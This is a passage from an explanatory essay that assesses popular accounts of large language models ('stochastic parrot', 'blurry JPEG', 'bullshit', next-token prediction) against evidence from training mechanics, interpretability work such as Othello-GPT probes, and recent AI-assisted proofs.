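# How accurate popular explanations of language models are, and whether they steer policy

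## What language models do and what the popular accounts claim

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies have built products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models. Journalists, lawyers and officials usually have only a sentence or so to explain a model, and a few explanations have become common: it only predicts the next word, it is a parrot, it is a blurred copy of the web, it has no regard for truth, it learns as a student learns. Most of these are deflationary accounts, which make a model sound simple, often simpler than it is. The comparison with a student is a humanising account, which likens a model to a human mind. All of these accounts contain some truth. Judging how much is a technical matter, and finding out whether any court, regulator or legislature has decided something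 because of one means checking those bodies' records. Both questions are hard to follow without some idea of how a model produces an answer to a user's question.

### One sentence from start to finish

Before a language model can process the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The splits don't always match the meaningful parts of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats each of the six words in the sentence about Australia as one token.

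The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. The model uses the last vector to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

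A language model uses two kinds of numbers. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every user and every text. The activations are temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular text.

Training sets the weights by scoring the model's probabilities against real text. The score is the loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))

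Here x_t is the token at position t and T is the number of tokens. The term p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1)) is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came at position t, when it had only the earlier tokens to go on. The logarithm makes a confident mistake expensive. With invented probabilities, the example comes out like this:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | −log p |
|---|---|---|
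| The | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| capital | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| of | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Australia | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Canberra | 0.7 | 0.36 |

The average loss, 2.72, is what a program would score if it had to guess evenly among about fifteen tokens every time. Most of the loss here comes from words that nobody could foresee, but the loss on "Canberra" is low only if something in the weights ties it to Australia and to capitals. The training software works out which small change to each weight would lower L, makes all the changes at once, and moves on to the next stretch of text. The same procedure would have produced a low loss on "Sydney" if the training text had repeated that error often enough. A model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model, and researchers disagree about what this objective implies for it.

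To produce text, the software has to pick one token at a time from the probabilities the model calculates. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.70 and "Sydney" 0.12, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The simplest rule is to always take the most probable token. More often, the software draws at random according to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. It raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results so they sum to 1. At temperature 1, "Canberra" is about six times as likely as "Sydney"; at 0.5 it is 34 times as likely, and at 2 only about two and a half times. The software then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. Someone who gets the answer "Sydney" has seen a single draw, and at temperature 1 the same model would produce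 it about once in eight tries.

A base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question is often not an answer. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in The Argument against the slogans, demonstrates this with GPT-2, an early base model. Given the prompt "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued with a made-up clause about "the first president ever to resign under fire". The demonstration is vivid but a little unfair, because GPT-2 is also very small, as the column concedes, and that is part of why it differs from a current assistant.

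In post-training, developers train the base model further on examples of requests and suitable responses, then on people's ratings of its outputs. Many recent models are also trained on problem-solving, so that they write out intermediate steps before they answer. After post-training, a model responds to "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra" instead of another line of a quiz. Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) illustrates this with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights are public. Part of its political censorship is in the weights and part is in filters on the company's servers. Outsiders who downloaded the weights avoided the filters, but they had to retrain the model or edit its weights to remove the rest of the censorship.

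Users interact with a product in which the model is one component. Other software puts hidden instructions before the user's text. It may also add outside documents to the input (retrieval), run a search or calculation when the model's output calls for one, or screen the answer. Lin distinguishes three places where such a product holds information: the weights, the current input, and outside stores such as logs and user profiles. If the product has retrieved an encyclopaedia page on Australia, the word "Canberra" can come from that page; otherwise it has to come from the weights. If the user mentions living in Canberra, the remark is in the input and may also be saved in a profile, which the software pastes into later conversations. The weights don't change unless the company trains on its logs. The added software can change what a system can do. GeneGPT, a model with access to public genetics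 databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, according to figures Lin cites.

### The popular accounts as claims

A reader of The Argument objected to the column, arguing that every language model is still a next-token predictor at every stage, and that post-training only shifts the predictions. This is correct as a description of the output step, and Lin agrees. The column criticized the conclusions readers draw from that description. The column borrows Joseph Heath's term "highbrow misinformation" for statements that are rarely false as worded but still mislead. The popular accounts of language models can easily mislead in this way, because each has a weak version that is easy to defend and a strong version from which the interesting conclusions follow.

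| | Popular account | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only word statistics | The training of a base model rewards next-token prediction and nothing else, and each output token comes from a probability distribution. | The computation behind the probabilities is a record of which words follow which, with no intermediate steps of reasoning or planning. |
| 2 | No world model | A model trained on text alone has had descriptions of things to learn from and never the things. | No internal states mirror the structure of what a text is about and help to produce the output. |
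| 3 | No truth signal | Next-token training does not reward truth as such, and fluent output can be false. | No internal state differs between true and false statements. |
| 4a | The weights hold copies | Near-exact copies of some training texts are recoverable from the weights. | The weights are an archive of the training text, and the output is material copied out of it. |
| 4b | The weights hold no training text | The weights are numbers with no readable passages among them, and most training texts are not recoverable from them. | No particular training text is recoverable from the weights. |
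| 5 | It learns or thinks like a person | A model generalises from examples and does tasks for which people need thought. | It learns or thinks by the same kind of process as a person, so that what holds for a human reader or speaker holds for it. |

The claims call for different kinds of evidence. To argue against the strong version of claim 1, researchers would have to find a circuit, a set of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable computation other than looking up word sequences. To test claims 2 and 3, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property off a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. To show that the model uses it, researchers perform an intervention, in which they deliberately change the activations and check whether the output changes as they predicted. This field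 of research is called interpretability.

Claims 4a and 4b concern memorisation, which is a property of a model's weights. A model has memorised a training text if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of the text from the weights. Extraction means getting the model to output that text. A single long extraction refutes the strong version of 4b, but a failed attempt proves little, since a better prompt might have worked. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, notes that most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training data, though that fraction can still include a great many individual passages. The weak versions of 4a and 4b may therefore both be true of the same model, so two sides in a dispute over copying can each make an accurate claim about it.

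Claim 2 depends heavily on definitions. Søgaard counts something as a world model if it can be drawn as a graph over a broad range of everyday concepts and some of the links make sense to people. WordNet, a database of related English words, passes that test. By this standard it would be surprising if language models had no world model. The version in the table is stricter, because it also requires the states to play a part in producing the output. Søgaard also separates inferential meaning, the relations between expressions (to buy a car is to buy a vehicle), from referential meaning, the tie between words and the things they stand for. Søgaard suspects that many people who say models have "syntax but no semantics" would, if pressed, grant that models have inferential meaning. If so, their position is closer to the weak version of claim 2 than it sounds.

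The accuracy of claim 5 depends largely on whether it is about behaviour or mechanism. The Argument advises readers to predict what Claude will do on a computer task by asking what a very smart and motivated human would do. That could be good advice even if nothing inside the model resembled human thought, but it can fail in unexpected places. In a classic psychological test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and a child has to say what the character believes is inside. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, passed the original test, but when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, it often still answered "chocolate", as Keller and Eisenmann recount. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared once the text stated that a person can see into a transparent bag. The errors may therefore have come from what the model had learned about bags rather than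 about beliefs. Either way, a person would seldom make that mistake, though the model is now several generations old.

### Where the slogans came from

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. They discussed BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, before any chat assistant was widely used. In lecture slides, Bender (2025) says the paper covered environmental costs, financial costs that shut researchers out, vast and poorly documented datasets, and synthetic text that can reproduce oppression and mislead people. The paper was in the news before it was published. Bender's page of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, includes stories from December 2020, three months before the conference, about Gebru's exit from Google.

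*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* uses its famous phrase in a passage about how readers interpret text. It argues that people in conversation keep track of what the other person believes and intends, and that they do the same when they read text with no speaker behind it. Readers therefore supply the coherence they see in such text. According to the paper, a model produces text with no intention to communicate, no "model of the world" and no idea of what the reader is thinking. It does this by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data without reference to meaning. The passage leads up to a list of harms and warns that people will trust such text as if somebody had meant it. A footnote proposes a test of real communicative intent, which is whether the system or the organisation deploying it is accountable for the truth of the text.

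The strong versions of claims 1 and 2 were there from the start, so careless repetition does not fully explain them. The paper gives two grounds for them. First, researchers had removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding and shown how far the models relied on them, which is evidence about the models of that time. Second, the paper makes a theoretical argument that language pairs form with meaning, while the training data contains only form. If that argument is sound, it applies to any model trained only on text, however large.

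Most later uses of the phrase left out the harms. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, blames the title, arguing that a slogan gets about five words and these were the five that people repeated. In *🎯🦜*, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) rereads the original passage line by line and takes a stochastic parrot to be a system that produces fluent text "with no informed intention" and operates without accountability. Discoveries about a model's internal states would have little bearing on that claim. Of the three original denials, Salvaggio finds the one about the reader's state of mind hardest to accept, because an industry now tunes these systems to the reactions of an imagined reader.

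The comparison with a compressed image comes from *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, a New Yorker essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023). The essay starts with a Xerox photocopier that in 2013 copied a floor plan and labelled three rooms of different sizes with the same area, 14.13 square metres. The photocopier had stored one label for all three rooms to save space, so the copy was legible but wrong. Chiang suggests that a language model also loses information when it compresses the web, and that its false statements are artefacts of the compression.

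Chiang's comparison of a language model to a compressed file of the web can support either claim about copying. The comparison itself suggests claim 4a, but Chiang also writes that a user will never get an exact match, because the system does not store the words themselves. This is the strong version of 4b, and it is too strong, since Lin notes that models do reproduce snippets of their training text, especially boilerplate and famous passages. Chiang's evidence that the compression involves no real understanding is also out of date. Chiang concluded that GPT-3 had not derived the principles of arithmetic because it got only about ten per cent of sums with five-digit numbers right. Keller and Eisenmann report that by 2025 language models were performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. To Chiang's credit, the essay says the analogy would no longer hold if models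 produced text good enough to train new models on. But that condition concerns the quality of the text, and a model could meet it and still hold memorised passages.

The best-known source of claim 3 is *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024), by three philosophers at the University of Glasgow. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that bullshit need not be false, but that the bullshitter misrepresents what he is doing. Hicks and colleagues distinguish "soft" bullshit, produced without concern for truth, from "hard" bullshit, which is also meant to mislead the audience about that lack of concern. They are confident that models produce the soft kind and more tentative about the hard kind, which depends on whether a model can have intentions.

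This indifference concerns what a system is for. A human bullshitter may know the facts and ignore them, and a model could likewise have an internal truth signal that its output does not reflect. The strong version of claim 3 therefore does not follow from the philosophers' argument. Their premise that models are built only to produce human-like text is also less well supported for assistants than for base models, since developers use post-training to favour accurate answers, as The Argument points out.

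Humanising accounts have no single founding text. Lin finds the terms "superhuman reasoners" and "proto-agents" in recent writing, and Hicks and colleagues would add "hallucination", the usual term for a model's false statements. The word suggests a system that perceives the world and has temporarily misperceived it.

### How an analogy becomes a general account

Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, calls the results folk theories, meaning informal explanations that people, including experts, use to make sense of a technology and decide how to treat it. A folk theory forms when someone takes a real feature of current systems, such as the next-token objective or the lack of a body, out of its original argument and uses it to explain what all such systems are or could become. This describes the history of the blurry JPEG fairly well. It fits the stochastic parrot slightly less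 well, because the original sentence was already general. Later users removed its date and the argument about harm.

To diagnose these errors Lin uses four distinctions, all of which the sentence about Canberra has already needed:

- the pretraining objective and the deployed system
- the distribution that a model has learned and a particular sample from it
- memory in the weights, in the current input and in outside storage
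- competence at a task and agency, that is, having beliefs, desires or intentions

Six popular misconceptions come from confusing different aspects of language models. Calling a model "just autocomplete" mistakes the training objective for the whole system. Calling it "the average of the internet" mistakes the bland samples that cautious product settings produce for the full distribution, which also contains rare and strange things. People who believe that models merely memorise their training data mistake the weights for a lookup table. Users who think a chatbot remembers everything about them, or nothing, overlook that there are three kinds of memory. Post-training changes the weights themselves, so it is not a removable filter over a neutral core. Finally, the opposite claims "it thinks like a human" and "it understands nothing" both confuse competence with agency.

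Lin's strongest evidence concerns the gap between a model and the system around it. In a 2024 trial, GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, while physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 points higher, a statistically insignificant difference. A later trial used the same cases but had the clinician and the model assess each one separately before the model wrote a synthesis. Clinicians' accuracy then reached 82 to 85 per cent, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. A single claim about what GPT-4 can do would have been wrong for at least one of these arrangements.

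The taxonomy is less conclusive in other respects. Lin's paper is conceptual, and it neither measures how common each misconception is nor reports new experiments on the inside of a model. Lin states that current models lack human-like understanding but does not try to prove it. The taxonomy does not cover an internal truth signal, and it has no separate entry for claim 4b, although "the weights hold no training text" is as much a slogan as its opposite. Lin also applies the taxonomy to academic publishers' AI rules, an early attempt to find these errors in official documents.

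### Four questions for a policy document

Hicks and colleagues give a reason for caring about the slogans: descriptions of a new technology, metaphors included, guide how policymakers understand it. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim, and quotations alone are weak evidence for it. A judge may write that a chatbot predicts the next word and then decide the case on the terms of a contract. Four questions keep such cases apart from the ones that matter more:

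1. Does one of the popular accounts appear in the document?
2. Does the reasoning rely on it?
3. Would the outcome change without it?
4. Is the account wrong, in the version that the document uses?

A decision-maker can rely on a claim without the claim affecting the outcome. A regulator might cite claim 4b in one paragraph and give an independent legal ground for the same result in the next. Correcting the claim would then change the text but not the decision. A decision can also depend on an account that is correct, as when a court needs only the weak version of claim 4a. An error about language models has changed a decision only where the answer to all four questions is yes. Whether the outcome would have changed is the hardest to establish, because nobody can rerun a judgment or a vote. The best available evidence is usually a second ground that the decision-makers stated, or a comparable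 body that started from a different description of the technology and reached a different result.

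## What follows from being trained to predict the next word

People who say that a model only handles word statistics have seldom looked at what it computes. They usually infer this from its training. A base model is scored on how well it predicts text, so they conclude that predicting text is all it does, and that it must do so by counting words. Neither conclusion obviously follows. The best-known attempt to derive a limit on language models from their training alone is a thought experiment about an octopus.

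### The octopus argument

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. It defines meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding an expression then means recovering i from e.

In the story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is very intelligent and good at finding statistical patterns, but it starts with no English and cannot see the islands. O eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because it only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O has never come across coconuts or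 rope, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. A may accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. O fails, because a useful answer depends on knowing what the words refer to.

Without the animals, the argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning links expressions to intentions, and those intentions concern things outside language.
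2. Text contains the expressions without the intentions.
3. Expressions alone carry too little information to reconstruct the link, however many of them a learner sees.
4. A system trained only on text therefore cannot learn meaning, and its use of language will eventually go wrong.

The first half of step 4 depends heavily on the definition. Bender and Koller suggest that if text-only systems one day translate very accurately, this might only show that translation doesn't require understanding. The second half is a prediction, which they tested on GPT-2. Its advice about the bear included punching it with a stick and running to the store. In five attempts to complete "Three plus five equals", it produced seven, six, ten, five and a line of dialogue with no number. They argued that the sum was beyond any pure language model. But GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released the same year, could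 do sums of this size, so the failure was due to GPT-2's limits rather than to text prediction itself.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein object to step 3. They argue that a capable reader of text can form hypotheses about what produced it, much as scientists infer things too small to see from patterns they can observe, so a clever enough octopus could work out a lot about catapults. They concede that there is limited direct evidence that language models form explicit hypotheses, and they have no firm view on whether O represents the catapult. They also point out that many current models process images as well as text. Bender and Koller themselves exempt such systems, since they accept that photographs or other links to the world could supply what text lacks.

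None of this establishes the strong version of claim 1. Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn syntax from form alone, and even structures that linguists use to analyse sentences. They stipulate in their story that O works by matching new messages to similarly worded old ones, so a reader who concludes from it that language models work like O has mistaken a premise for a conclusion.

### An objective does not specify a method

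The training loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to tokens, not on how it arrived at them. Two models that give the same probabilities get the same loss, even if one looks up its answers and the other works them out. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make this point against what they call the deflationary view, which holds that a model works like an n-gram program. Such a program counts how often each word has followed a given run of words. After "The best pet is a", it would compare its counts for "dog" and "cat". Beckmann and Queloz agree that language models learn some statistics of this kind, but the training objective does not imply that they learn nothing else.

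In one small experiment, a model changed its method while its task stayed the same. Researchers trained it on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the model soon got every training sum right but did badly on new sums, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general procedure and got the new sums right too. Researchers call this delayed switch grokking. A model with a single task is very different from a chatbot, but the experiment shows that rewarding correct predictions can lead to either memorisation or a general procedure.

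Pretraining minimises prediction error, but it does not follow that a model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy. The linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, find a version of it in their own field. Noam Chomsky observed in 1957 that simple statistics over strings of words cannot separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and some linguists conclude that language models cannot represent grammar because they train on strings. Futrell and Mahowald reply that, by the same reasoning, people who learn a language from sounds could represent only sounds. Søgaard points out that the related slogan "all syntax, no semantics" needs the unstated premise that learning syntax can never produce semantics. That premise is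 an empirical claim, which people who use the slogan tend to assume.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares training to evolution. Natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a maths problem is not thinking about either. Alexander adds a closer parallel, the theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. The comparison with evolution is a good counterexample because it shows that a process can select for one thing and produce something that does another, but it doesn't show what language models do. Alexander also says that the result looks like "good, normal thinking" in both humans and AIs, which moves towards claim 5 and needs its own evidence.

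Some limits can be known before a model is trained. Millière and Buckner mention mathematical proofs that the standard architecture cannot perform certain computations without modifications or extra steps. The training objective also influences which method a model learns. Futrell and Mahowald describe networks that learned to turn statements into questions with a crude rule about word order. Later researchers trained models on the same data with a different, more realistic objective, and those models learned the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure.

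### Why a table of counts is not enough

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that holds conversations by looking up each reply in a database of all possible exchanges. We can show by arithmetic that a language model doesn't work this way, so the extreme form of claim 1, which treats a model as roughly a Blockhead with a table of word counts as its database, is wrong.

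Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a table records which token followed each run of five tokens in the training text. There are 50,000⁵ possible runs, or about 3 × 10²³. A training text of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion different runs, so the table covers at most one in 20 billion possible runs.

This overstates the problem, because most possible runs are gibberish that nobody will ever write. A fairer estimate counts only plausible text. The invented probabilities for the sentence about Canberra amounted to a guess among about fifteen tokens at each step. That gives only about 760,000 runs of five tokens, which the training text could easily cover. But there are 15²⁰ runs of twenty tokens, about the length of one sentence, which is again about 3 × 10²³. The table is then as empty as before, and current models respond to inputs of many thousands of tokens.

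A program could cope with a missing entry by looking up a shorter run of words, as older n-gram programs did, but it would then lose the earlier words. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are" to agree with "keys", but a program that used only the nearest noun would choose "is". Millière and Buckner review tests of this kind, which show that modern models respond to the structure of the sentence. In one study they describe, researchers trained models only on text in which subjects stood right next to their verbs. The models still made the verb agree when many words separated it from its subject. A table of counts could not have supplied those answers, because the training text contained no such sentences.

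A language model must generalise somehow. Søgaard explains this with fill-in-the-blank tests. A person who has memorised Shakespeare's sonnets can complete "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou" with "viewest". Anyone else has to guess, and so does a model that is too small to store everything it reads.

The arithmetic doesn't show that the guessing is deep. A model might treat similar words as interchangeable and apply rules of thumb that work only on problems similar to familiar examples. Millière and Buckner call this the sophisticated sceptic's position, and some evidence supports it. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The total is 190, because the size of the kiwis is irrelevant. Every model the researchers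 tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems with such distractions than on the originals. Those models are now old, and a model can fail for reasons other than lack of ability. But the result fits a system that had partly learned what such problems usually look like.

Beckmann and Queloz suggest that both kinds of processing exist in the same model. If they are right, no single mechanism will explain everything a model does, and it is more useful to ask which mechanism handles a given task.

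### What changes after pretraining

The name "next-token prediction" makes even pretraining sound more short-sighted than it is. *next token prediction is a misleading term*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, explains that when a model predicts a token badly, training adjusts the computations on all the earlier tokens that contributed. A model can therefore lower its loss by computing something early that only becomes useful much later. Interpretability researchers have found examples of this, such as a model choosing a rhyme before it writes the line.

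Instruction tuning, the first stage of post-training, is usually still next-token prediction, with the same loss and a better choice of text. Reinforcement learning is different. The model writes a complete response y, a person or a program gives it a score R(y), and training changes the weights to raise the average score:

J = E[R(y)]

The formula contains no x_t, the token that came next in a real text, because there is no reference text to predict. Suppose the task is 17 × 24, and a program awards 1 point for an answer of 408 and 0 for anything else. The model makes eight attempts and gets two right, so the average score is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the software raises the log-probability of every token in the correct attempts, with a weight of 0.75 (the score minus the average), and lowers it for every token in the wrong attempts, with a weight of 0.25. The score depends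 only on the final answer, so a route to 408 that no person has ever written down still earns 1 point, and a wrong answer earns 0 even if it is common on the web.

After pretraining, the training software still adjusts the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This is why two people can describe the same system in opposite ways and both cite how it was built.

### Harper, Piper and the reader's objection

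In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word comes next. Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument with two arguments, the first about training and the second about behaviour. For the first, Piper compared how GPT-2 and Claude responded when asked who was president in 1880 and told to "answer in iambic pentameter". GPT-2 treated the instruction as part of a story and invented a Mrs. Taylor and her letters, while Claude wrote a poem, though not a very good one. For the second, Piper described how Claude installed GPT-2 on Piper's laptop within five minutes while modifying a video game in another tab.

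Piper also asks how a model that could only produce likely text can produce very unlikely text on request. This argument is weaker, because text that would otherwise be unlikely becomes likely once the request for it is in the input.

The reader who objected that every stage is still next-token prediction also claimed that almost all of a model's information comes from the base model. The reader is right that the model still outputs next-token predictions at every stage. Lambert's 2026 lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* also defines a language model by its next-token probabilities.

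Much of the disagreement comes from the word "prediction". When a base model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.70, 0.70 is an estimate of how often that word would come next in text of this kind. After reinforcement learning, 0.70 is the rate at which the system will choose "Canberra" at temperature 1, and it depends partly on which responses earned high scores. Both are distributions over tokens, as the reader says, but only the first is a forecast of what people write, which is what Harper's sentence describes. Harper's contrast between guessing and thinking also fails, because the fact that a system outputs probabilities doesn't rule out any particular way of working them out.

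Piper overstates the case in the other direction by crediting post-training with almost all of the intelligent behaviour of current systems. The comparison with GPT-2 cannot establish that, because GPT-2 is so small. Millière and Buckner note that a model trained only to predict text may learn to translate or solve mathematical problems without being trained for either. By attributing so much to post-training, Piper comes close to accepting the slogan for base models. Alexander, who wrote partly in response to the objections Piper received, doesn't accept it even for base models.

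### What the proofs of 2026 show about mechanism

People often infer from claim 1 that a model cannot go beyond its training text. A mathematical proof tested this directly in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the next day independent mathematicians verified the steps with several proof-checkers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) titled a blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, then added a note for readers who missed the irony and thought the title insulted the models.

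A model trained to predict the next word can produce results that are not in its training text. Claude cannot have copied its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the training text contained no proof. Levent Alpöge guided the approach for part of the way, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) devotes a section to how much he mattered. The proof was also one of many AI results. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, lists the disproof in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September and hundreds of further results in October.

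De Toffoli and Duede object that a real proof has to give people insight, and that these do not. The Riemann proof is hard to learn from. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's own guess that most of it is unnecessary. But this is a disagreement about what mathematics is for, and a correct derivation can be new even if nobody understands it.

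The proofs show much less about how Claude found them, because a checker confirms only that each step follows from earlier ones. Claude may have planned the argument far ahead, generated huge numbers of candidate steps and kept those that passed, or done some of both. It can't have guessed blindly, since the chance of producing one particular run of twenty tokens at random is about 1 in 10⁹⁴. Its probabilities must therefore have favoured useful steps in situations that no text had described. A sceptic can argue that every single step resembled something in the training text, but if recombining familiar steps is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, calling it shallow no longer helps much in predicting what a model will be unable to do.

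The proofs also don't settle the dispute with Bender and Koller. Bender and Koller discuss a model trained on computer code and accept that unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, could give a learner partial access to what the code means. A proof-checker provides similar feedback. A system trained with such feedback learned from more than text, so its success is not a counterexample to an argument about text alone.

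## Models trained on games, maps and orbits: tests for a world model

Bender and Koller's octopus learned only from messages and never saw the islands. It is hard to test how much such a learner could work out from ordinary English, because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a newspaper article and compare it with a model's activations. Researchers have therefore trained small models on worlds they can describe completely, such as a board game, the streets of Manhattan or planets orbiting a star. Most of these models have the same basic architecture as a large language model and learn by predicting the next token. The researchers know where every piece, taxi or planet is at each step, so they can check whether the model's internal states match those positions.

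### What counts as a world model

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "world model" has no precise definition. In reinforcement learning, it usually means a predictor of what happens next. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one network to model a game environment and a second, smaller one to act using that model. A survey with the same main title, *World Models* (2026), still defines the term as an internal model of how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions.

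Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require a model to represent the current state of the world, but not to predict the effects of actions. A simple probe must be able to read the state from the activations. An equally simple probe must fail on the raw input and on the output, since otherwise the network did no interesting work. Changing the represented state must also change the output as predicted. This definition is close to the one in claim 2.

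Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, collects looser definitions in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Several require a world model to be abstract, capture causes and be easy to use. She also describes a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which runs from a lookup table to a map, an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets) and a simulator. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a simulator can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

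Whether even a trivial program has a world model depends on the definition. Li and colleagues imagine one that looks up each sequence of tic-tac-toe moves in a table and returns the resulting board.

| Definition of a world model | Does the lookup program have one? |
|---|---|
| It predicts the next state from the moves | Yes, perfectly |
| It computes the state internally and uses it to produce a different output | No, the board is the output |
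| It is abstract and can answer new questions | No, it has only stored answers |

### Finding the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as "E3 D3 C5". They did not give it the rules, a board or any indication that C4 is next to B4. After training, its top choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

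Othello-GPT had not simply memorised games. The researchers trained another copy without the games that begin with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate on games it had never seen was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes, the simplest kind, were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time, but never less than 25% of the time on the untrained network.

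In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell explains why this was weak evidence. A powerful probe might compute the board itself from a compressed list of moves in the activations. The untrained network is a useful control, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a trained network could store the moves in a form easier to decode.

The interventions were more convincing. The researchers adjusted the activations until the probe read one square differently, such as black instead of white, and then let the model finish its computation. If Othello-GPT used this internal board, it should now predict the moves that were legal on the edited board. Measured against that board, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors (illegal moves included or legal moves missed), compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared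 with 2.59, so the model could not have been recalling similar positions.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the earlier linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, so the code for a black disc switches every turn. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for the colour labels. The researchers could also change the colour of a disc on the model's internal board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

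Mitchell, who was unimpressed by the first paper, tried with collaborators to disprove this result and failed. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. All seven learned similar features of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that needed no labelled boards, so the finding is not limited to one small network.

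### A board assembled from local rules

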